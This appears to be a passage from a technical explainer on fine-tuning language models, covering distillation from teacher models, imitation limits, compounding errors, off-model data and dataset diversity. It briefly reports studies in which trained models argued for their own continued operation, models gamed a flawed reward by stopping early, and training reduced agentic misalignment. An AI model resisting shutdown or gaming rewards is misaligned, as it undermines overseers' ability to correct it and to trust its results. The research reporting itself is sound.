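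Anthropic also warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In 2023, however, imitation models became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT output, and they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. The choice of prompts probably explains the difference. General conversations include refusals for the student to copy, but a set of mathematics and coding problems contains few or none.

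Most of the experimental results from 2023 have held up. Students still learn style sooner than accuracy, and judges can still miss the difference, as GPT-4o did with GSM8K solutions. The starting model still matters a great deal. LIMO, for example, got a much weaker result with an older Qwen model. There is also no good evidence that a modest amount of general chat data can give a student its teacher's factual knowledge.

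The conclusion that imitation is a "false promise" has held up less well. Gudibande and colleagues allowed for two exceptions, a much larger amount of imitation data and a better base model, and developers now have both for reasoning. But the researchers also advised open-source developers to work on better base models instead of taking the "shortcut" of imitation, which would now be poor advice for a developer who wants a small model that is good at mathematics.

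### Whether a copy can exceed its teacher

Imitation might let a company catch up with a competitor but not overtake it. Gudibande and colleagues expected the teacher's abilities to be a rough upper limit for the student. DeepSeek's researchers gave the same argument about human teachers as one reason for training R1-Zero without SFT.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this claim. Suppose $k$ experts write the training responses, and for each prompt $x$ we pick one of them at random. If expert $i$ gives response $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$, the training data follow the average

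$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

With unlimited data and no limits on what the model can represent, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces this average exactly. Its expected score $R$ is then the average of the experts' scores,

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

and an average can't be higher than the best of the numbers that go into it.

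However, the proof assumes that the model picks each response with the probability it learned. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the model choose its most likely response more often. At a temperature close to zero, it chooses that response nearly every time, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

Suppose a doctor, a lawyer and a chef all answer the same set of multiple-choice questions. Each question has ten options, and a third of the questions come from each field. Each expert is always right in their own field and guesses in the other two, so each scores 40% overall. Averaged across the three experts, the correct answer to any question has a probability of 40%, and each wrong answer has a probability of about 7%. A model that samples from these probabilities also scores 40%. If it always picks the most likely answer, it scores 100%, better than any of the experts it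 learned from.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters, on written records of games from the website Lichess, using only games by players up to a certain rating. The records included the moves and the result but no ratings or rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

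For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes, many of which the vote removes.

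A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, didn't play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its training games were less varied, and they did find less variety in the players' moves in common positions. If most players make the same mistake, a majority vote keeps it. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results are about removing errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could.

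The effect is harder to get from a single AI teacher. A model can learn to avoid its teacher's random mistakes, but lowering the teacher's sampling temperature could also reduce them. Long solutions rarely share the same wording, so choosing the most likely next token isn't the same as choosing the most common answer. A developer can instead sample many solutions and take the most common answer. When DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, the model's AIME accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. A student trained on solutions that reach the most common answer would therefore learn from better examples than the teacher usually produces.

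Checking the answers can also raise the quality of the examples. If a teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts and the developer keeps only the correct attempts, every example for that problem has the right answer. The gain may be small, since filtering out wrong answers gave no benefit in the OpenThoughts experiments. RL after SFT is a more direct way to surpass the teacher, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have found them.

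### Errors that compound over long tasks

A student can also fall well short of its teacher even when it imitates each step almost perfectly. During SFT, the text before each token comes from the training example. When the model answers a prompt after training, it continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. A student trained only on its teacher's good work may not have learned how to continue after an error.

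Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Their examples were programs that learned to play video games by copying an expert. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and the student makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations that the teacher gets into. If $J$ is the expected cost of the whole task, with a cost of at most 1 per step, then

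$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square arises because the first mistake could happen at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\epsilon$ at each, and could ruin up to $T$ steps.

The table shows this for a student that makes a mistake once in every 1,000 steps. It compares a student that always recovers immediately with one that gets every step wrong after its first mistake.

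| Length of task | Wrong steps if it recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers | Upper bound, $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

At 1,000 steps the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the number of steps in the task. In the column for a student that never recovers, the expected number of wrong steps rises about 75-fold when the task grows from 100 to 1,000 steps.

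Language models must usually do much better than this worst case. If one token in 1,000 were a fatal mistake, a solution of 10,000 tokens would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of success, yet models trained on long solutions solve many competition problems. Either their fatal mistakes must be far rarer, or they must recover from most of their mistakes. Training on examples from reasoning models probably helps with recovery, because the examples often include a mistake followed by a correction. Recovery may be harder for an agent working on a computer, since it can't restore a file after deleting the only copy.

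*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes a solution called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer first trains the student on the teacher's demonstrations. The student then attempts the task itself, and the teacher provides the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached. The developer adds these situations and actions to the training data, retrains the student on the full dataset, and repeats the process.

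The student now trains on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. If its error rate in those situations is $\epsilon$, the bound becomes

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + u\,T\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong step can add to the cost of the rest of the task, assuming the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher could always put things right immediately, $u$ would be about 1, and the student in the example would make 0.1 extra mistakes in 100 steps instead of as many as 10. If a mistake is impossible to undo, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. The error rate may also be higher than in ordinary imitation, because the student's own situations can be messier than the teacher's.

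### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies the same principle to language models. The student writes a response, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible token at every point in that response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A common form of the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

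where KL is the same measure of distance between probabilities that self-distillation uses. The important difference from SFT is that the response $y$ comes from the student.

For example, suppose a student writes that 17 × 6 is 92, instead of 102, in the middle of a long solution. A strong teacher would seldom make this mistake, so ordinary SFT would rarely show the student how to continue from it. In on-policy distillation, the teacher can give a low probability to "92" and then a high probability to a word such as "wait" that starts a correction. The student can learn both to avoid the mistake and to recover from it.

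This also gives the student much more feedback than RL does, because the teacher evaluates every token, while RL often gives only one score per attempt. Verma mentions that Alibaba's Qwen team used on-policy distillation to reach a mathematics score on par with leading models, with about a tenth of the computation RL needed. Verma also turned to the method when RL stopped improving a 14-billion-parameter model at fixing bugs in whole code repositories. As with the R1 students, the method requires an existing stronger teacher.

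On-policy distillation still limits the student to the teacher's level, since the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. It also needs those probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep private. A competitor that can only see Claude's text would have to use a cruder method, such as asking Claude to correct the student's answers.

### When the examples come from another model

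Having the student write its own responses also avoids pulling it towards an unfamiliar way of writing. De la Fuente and Conmy call responses written by any other model "off-model data", and found that training on it can make a student worse at unrelated tasks.

Two of the experiments, on concern for animals and on self-preservation, started with GPT-4.1's answers. In one version GPT-4.1 then rewrote each answer to make the reasons more explicit, and in another the student, Qwen3.5-4B, did. Before training, the student scored about 73% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. It scored 67–69% after training on its own rewrites, but only 57–60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5.

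Training on rewrites from Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, did no more damage than training on the student's own rewrites, so the problem isn't the teacher's greater strength. The damage was greater when the student had assigned the text a lower probability before training, although the teachers also differed in other ways that could have affected the result. A closely related teacher can also pass on hidden traits through subliminal learning, which works most reliably when both models have the same starting point.

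GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the intended traits better than the student's own rewrites did. Models trained on GPT-4.1's rewrites showed more concern for animals and argued harder for their own continued operation. A likely reason is that less familiar text has a higher loss and so changes the model more, in both good and bad ways.

The same trade-off appeared when de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B to reduce agentic misalignment. The table compares training on about 10,000 responses from Claude with several alternatives.

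| Training data | GPQA accuracy | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's responses | 48.0% | about 2% |
| Responses based on the same values, written by Qwen | 60.6% | 12.1% |
| Claude's responses, with no loss on the 5% of tokens that most surprised Qwen | 63.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude's responses, mixed with Qwen's answers to generic requests | 68.7% | 4.0% |

Mixing in Qwen's answers to generic requests, a technique known as replay, recovered about 94% of the lost accuracy. It also kept most of the improvement in behaviour, as long as the answers were included from the start.

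De la Fuente and Conmy checked whether the generic requests themselves were responsible by having Claude Sonnet answer the same ones. GPQA accuracy was 38.9% with Sonnet's answers in the mix and 71.7% with Qwen's in the same experiment. This comes from a single run, but the gap is far too large to be explained by small variations between runs, so replay evidently works because the student wrote the answers.

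Part of the lost accuracy came from unfinished responses. In one run without replay, Qwen3-32B gave a final answer to about 71% of the GPQA questions, down from 98% before training. A longer response limit wouldn't have helped much, because the model usually either answered quickly or never settled on an answer. It also did worse than before on the questions it finished, so part of the loss came from worse reasoning.

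The damage may also be narrower than these figures suggest. De la Fuente and Conmy ran other tests on the smaller animal-welfare models and found no clear difference on MMLU between those trained on off-model data and those trained on student-written data. Training lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by a similar amount with either kind of data.

The R1 students also trained on another model's responses, yet their reasoning improved, and the model trained on LIMO's mathematics solutions even did better on GPQA. The difference may be due to what each student could already do. LIMO started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had little training in long reasoning, so the reasoning it learned to imitate was much better than its own. Qwen3-32B already reasoned well, and training on Claude's responses shifted its style without teaching it any science. If this is right, training on another model's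 responses should help most with skills the student lacks and do the most harm to skills it already has.

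## Diversity, quality and quantity of data

More training data helps most when it covers something the existing data lack. A thousand varied examples can teach a model to write like an assistant, but a model that has to do well at mathematics, coding and following exact instructions usually needs data for each. "Diverse" can mean several things, and a recommendation to use diverse data may be based on a study of only one of them.

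### Four kinds of diversity

Suppose we have 100 training examples. Every prompt is "Summarise this article" followed by an article about football, and one person wrote all the responses. We could make this set more diverse in four ways without changing its size.

| Change to the 100 examples | Topics | Tasks | Wordings per task | Writers of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
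| Use articles on 20 subjects | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also ask for translations, headlines, timelines and lists of names | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Phrase the request in ten ways | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Have four people or models write the responses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Each change to the data should help with a different weakness. A model trained to summarise articles on 20 subjects may get better at summarising a court ruling, but it still has no practice at translation. Training on ten wordings of the request should help it recognise "give me the gist" as a request for a summary, but probably won't do much else.

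More variety isn't always better. Zhou and colleagues deliberately kept LIMA's training responses to one style. If four writers answer the same kind of request in four different ways, the model learns a mixture of them.

Collecting more data can increase one kind of diversity much faster than another. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a set of about 1.08 billion instructions, made by applying 4.3 million templates to pretraining documents. The number of different templates in use, $y$, grew with the number of documents, $x$, roughly as

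$$y = 16{,}891\,x^{0.24}$$

Doubling the number of documents therefore adds only about 18% more templates, so it takes about 18 times as many documents to double the number of templates. New documents keep adding topics, but the requests soon start to repeat.

### LIMA's ablations

In an ablation, researchers change or remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Zhou and colleagues ran three such experiments on their training data in 2023, using LLaMA 7B instead of the 65B model. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the responses on a scale of 1 to 6.

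Zhou and colleagues first compared a model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with one trained on 2,000 from wikiHow. Both sources have good answers, but every wikiHow prompt is a how-to question, while the Stack Exchange prompts vary in topic and type. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. The researchers acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. One obvious difference is length, as the wikiHow responses in LIMA's own training set averaged 1,811 tokens and the Stack Exchange ones about 525.

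The second ablation tested quality. A model trained on unfiltered Stack Exchange answers scored 0.5 points lower than one trained on filtered answers. However, the filters selected for style as well as quality. They kept only answers that the site's users had scored highly, but also removed those that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. Some of the 0.5-point difference may therefore come from responses that sounded more like an assistant's.

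In the third, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold, and the score didn't improve. They conclude that quantity alone may not help unless the prompts also become more varied, but they didn't test a larger set with more varied prompts. A helpfulness grade from ChatGPT could also stop rising once the style is right, even if accuracy on skills such as mathematics keeps improving.

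They also tried leaving out all the examples of one kind of task. As few as six examples could determine whether the model was able to write text with a complex structure. This is some evidence that a few examples matter a lot when no others cover the same task.

### How many different instructions a model needs

In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) measured how many different instructions a model has to train on before it can follow new ones. Each instruction was a rule for replacing letters, such as "iss → art", which turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, keeping the total at a million examples and varying the number of rules, so more rules meant fewer examples of each.

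Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples of each rule, while models trained on more than 1,000 rules did, even with only a few examples of each. A likely reason is that a model can memorise what to do for 200 rules, but with thousands of rules it is easier to learn to read the rule in the prompt.

*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiments, shows that having many rules isn't enough if they are all alike. In one test, every rule involved a regular pattern, such as characters that each repeat several times ("aaabbbccc"). The models could apply new rules with the same amount of repetition but got every rule with less repetition wrong. Combining two types of pattern didn't help, but combining three did, as long as there were more than 500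 rules.

Variety in the training texts mattered too. In another test, the letters to replace could occur between 1 and 20 times in a text. Models trained on 500 rules got 62% of these right if the number of occurrences had varied during training, but at most 7% if it had stayed the same. Models trained on 200 rules got none right either way.

Real training sets have many examples of common requests and few of rare ones. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell sharply when a few rules made up most of the examples, because the model had too few examples of the rest. With 10,000 rules or more, this imbalance hardly affected accuracy.

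These thresholds are poor targets for a real assistant because the models were tiny and had no pretraining, so they had to learn what an instruction is from these examples alone. A pretrained model starts with much of this ability, which is why Hewitt and colleagues could get one to answer general requests after training it only on poems. The number of different instructions matters more when the task is new. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word. With few different instructions, it learned only to leave a sentence unchanged when the instruction didn't apply.

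### Mixing in other kinds of data

*Only-IF* also tests diversity with real instruction data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 20,000 coding examples, and it averaged 64.2% on two coding benchmarks and a stricter version of each. When they replaced 2,000 of the examples with general instructions from Alpaca, the average rose to 67.1%, slightly above the 66.4% from training on 75,000 coding examples. When they replaced 5,000, the average was only 64.5%.

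The model's score rose from 62.2% to 68.3% on HumanEval but fell from 75.7% to 75.4% on MBPP. A second coding model improved on both benchmarks, so a small share of general data probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a general base model, on reasoning problems in mathematics, code and logic, with or without general instructions from Alpaca and OpenOrca, a similar collection. This varied the topics and the kinds of task.

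| Training examples | All tests | Instruction following | All tests except instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 reasoning problems | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 reasoning problems and 10,000 from OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 10,000 reasoning problems and 10,000 from Alpaca | 44.8 | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| 80,000 reasoning problems | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 70,000 reasoning problems and 10,000 from OpenOrca | 46.1 | 40.8 | 51.9 |

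Zhang and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quantity, since 20,000 mixed examples beat 80,000 reasoning problems overall. But this advantage comes entirely from instruction following, as the last column shows. On the other tests, the 80,000 reasoning problems did at least as well as either set of 20,000 mixed examples. The general instructions in the mixed sets taught a skill that even 80,000 reasoning problems did not.

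*RoboFollow* (2026), a newer study, tests how well a fine-tuned robot model follows instructions at four levels, from L0, where it did best, to L3. Changing only the wording, by training with five versions of each instruction instead of one, raised the score from 72.8% to 79.0% at L1 and from 41.5% to 53.0% at L3. At L2, the score rose from 31.6% to 37.8% with three wordings but fell back to 32.0% with five. Doubling the number of demonstrations per task raised scores at all four levels by 4 to 6 points, so the gaps between levels stayed about the same. More wordings evidently help in some unfamiliar situations but not in others.

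### Diverse examples before reinforcement learning

The benefit of diverse SFT data may not appear until after RL. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to do computer tasks by typing commands. Each training example was a trajectory, a record of the commands and results from one attempt at a task.

The study compared three sets of trajectories: a diverse set of 78,000 from many sources, a random sample of 13,600 from that set, and a narrow set of 13,600, mostly from two sources. GPT-5.4 labelled every trajectory for 60 skills, such as searching files or installing software. The random sample covered the same skills as the full diverse set, but the narrow set had almost no examples of running Python code, running tests or installing packages. The two smaller sets therefore differ in variety but not in size, though their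 sources may also differ in quality.

Yao and colleagues tested the models on four benchmarks of unfamiliar tasks. After SFT alone, the model trained on the narrow set and the model trained on the random sample had about the same average score. After both went through the same RL, the model that had started from the random sample did substantially better. A model trained with RL but no SFT did worst.

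To explain this, Yao and colleagues suggest that SFT supplies individual skills and RL mainly teaches the model to choose and combine them. In line with this, skills that were rare in the model's attempts before RL usually stayed rare afterwards. If they are right, a developer who compares datasets by testing models immediately after SFT may discard variety that would have helped after RL.

Variety seemed to matter less in the RL tasks. On a test of about 300 tasks kept out of training, covering eight categories, a model solved 32.3% after SFT and 53.9% after RL on all eight categories. It solved 53.6% after RL on only four categories and 49.2% after RL on two.

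The diverse set also seemed to protect against flawed rewards. In another experiment, RL gave partial credit for incomplete work, which models could earn by stopping early. A model first fine-tuned on the narrow set improved on the training tasks but got worse on other benchmarks, while one first fine-tuned on the diverse set improved on both. But this experiment used all 78,000 diverse trajectories, so the larger amount of data could explain the difference.

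### Why open recipes use so many examples

Leading open recipes use hundreds of times as many SFT examples as LIMA. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI post-trained a family of models. Its SFT set has 939,344 examples, of which 36% are mathematics, 15% coding, 12% general conversation, 12% safety, 11% knowledge tasks, 11% multilingual and 3% instructions with exact requirements. The developers first looked for the best data for each skill separately, then combined these sets and adjusted the mixture where a skill lagged.

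The developers then retrained the version with eight billion parameters, each time leaving out a different part of the data. The persona data in the table are prompts for mathematics, coding and following exact instructions. To vary these prompts, the developers had a model write them from the points of view of about 250,000 invented people.

| Data removed | Average of all tests | GSM8K | IFEval | Chat win rate | Safety |
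|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| All mathematics | 58.2 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| Safety | 58.0 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Real users' chats | 58.9 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Persona data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |

Removing each type of data mainly hurt the skill it targeted. Without the safety data, for example, the safety score fell by 18 points and the GSM8K score didn't fall. The average scores fell by only one or two points, but probably not by chance, because repeating the full training with five random seeds gave averages between 59.8 and 60.1. Diverse data therefore help largely because a general assistant needs many skills, and data for one skill do little for the others.

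The drop on IFEval needs some caution because the persona data include about 30,000 instructions written to cover the same 25 types of requirement that IFEval tests. A high score may therefore reflect practice on these types more than an ability to handle new ones. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 83.9% on IFEval after SFT but only 37.0% on IFBench, which has different and harder requirements.

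More data also helped when the mixture stayed the same. The Tulu 3 developers trained on smaller samples with the same proportions of each kind of data, and the average score kept rising up to the full set. Scores on GSM8K rose a lot, while accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell. The developers stopped at 939,344 examples to save the remaining prompts for preference tuning.

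SFT also takes little computation compared with the training that follows it. *mSFT* (2026) calculates that SFT took only about 3% of the post-training computation for OLMo 2, which used a set of almost the same size. A developer who already has the examples has little reason to stop at a thousand if the rest bring even a small improvement. In large mixtures, however, some parts start to overfit much earlier than others, so no single length of training suits all of them.

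*Olmo 3* continues this approach with long reasoning. The SFT set for its reasoning models covers mathematics, coding, exact instructions and general conversation, and includes all the mathematics prompts from OpenThoughts. Guha and colleagues' 7B OpenThoughts model was trained on examples covering only mathematics, coding and science. In the Olmo developers' tests, the 7B Olmo model after SFT and the OpenThoughts model were almost level on AIME 2025 (57.6% and 57.2%) and LiveCodeBench (67.8% and 68.0%). But on IFEval, which tests how well models follow exact instructions, Olmo scored 77.9% and the OpenThoughts model 51.7%. This gap is consistent with exact instructions needing their own examples, although the data may not explain all of it because the two started from different models.

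As with smaller training sets, the starting model can matter more than the data. In the Tulu 3 experiments, the 334,252 mathematics examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 23.5% to 31.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4% after training on the same full mixture.

### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve shows a model's score against the amount of training data. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) reports one for Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on up to 16,916 pairs of accounts of the same event or topic. From each pair, the model has to copy out the statements that agree, the statements that conflict, and those that appear in only one account. The scores below are F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the right statements and adds few wrong ones.

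| Training pairs | Statements that agree | Statements that conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 18.5 |
| 4,229 (25%) | 57.8 | 47.9 |
| 16,916 (100%) | 60.0 | 50.8 |

To find how much of the gain a quarter of the data gave, we have to subtract the score before training:

$$\frac{57.8 - 40.7}{60.0 - 40.7} \approx 0.89$$

A quarter of the data therefore gave 89% of the gain for statements that agree and 91% for those that conflict. Without subtracting the score from before training, a quarter of the data would seem to give 96% of the final result for statements that agree, but the model already had much of that score.

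Adding data helped less as the dataset grew. For statements that agree, the first 4,229 pairs added about 4 points per thousand, and the remaining 12,687 added about 0.17 per thousand. The increase from 25% to 100% of the data was two doublings, each adding about 1.1 points on average. If that continued, another 17,000 pairs would add roughly one more point. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that, beyond a certain point, extra examples mostly repeat what the model has already learned or add noise, and scores can fall.

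The steep early gain suggests that the model already had much of the skill. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 86.6 when Hossain and Karmaker gave it two statements and asked whether the statements agreed. It mainly had trouble finding the matching statements in the full texts. Some of the early gain may also come from learning which statements the reference answers tend to include, since other language models wrote most of those answers.

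A flat curve shows only that more of the same data would add little, not that the model has mastered the task. Its score of 50.8 on conflicting statements is still poor. Hossain and Karmaker's accounts came from factual news, political news and reviews of scientific papers. When they left the reviews out of training, the model's scores on reviews fell by 4.8 to 6.7 points. Reviews make up about 45% of the benchmark, but the learning curve suggests that removing that much data at random would lower scores by no more than about three points on either kind of statement in the table. Most of the drop therefore probably came from having no reviews to learn from rather than from having fewer examples.
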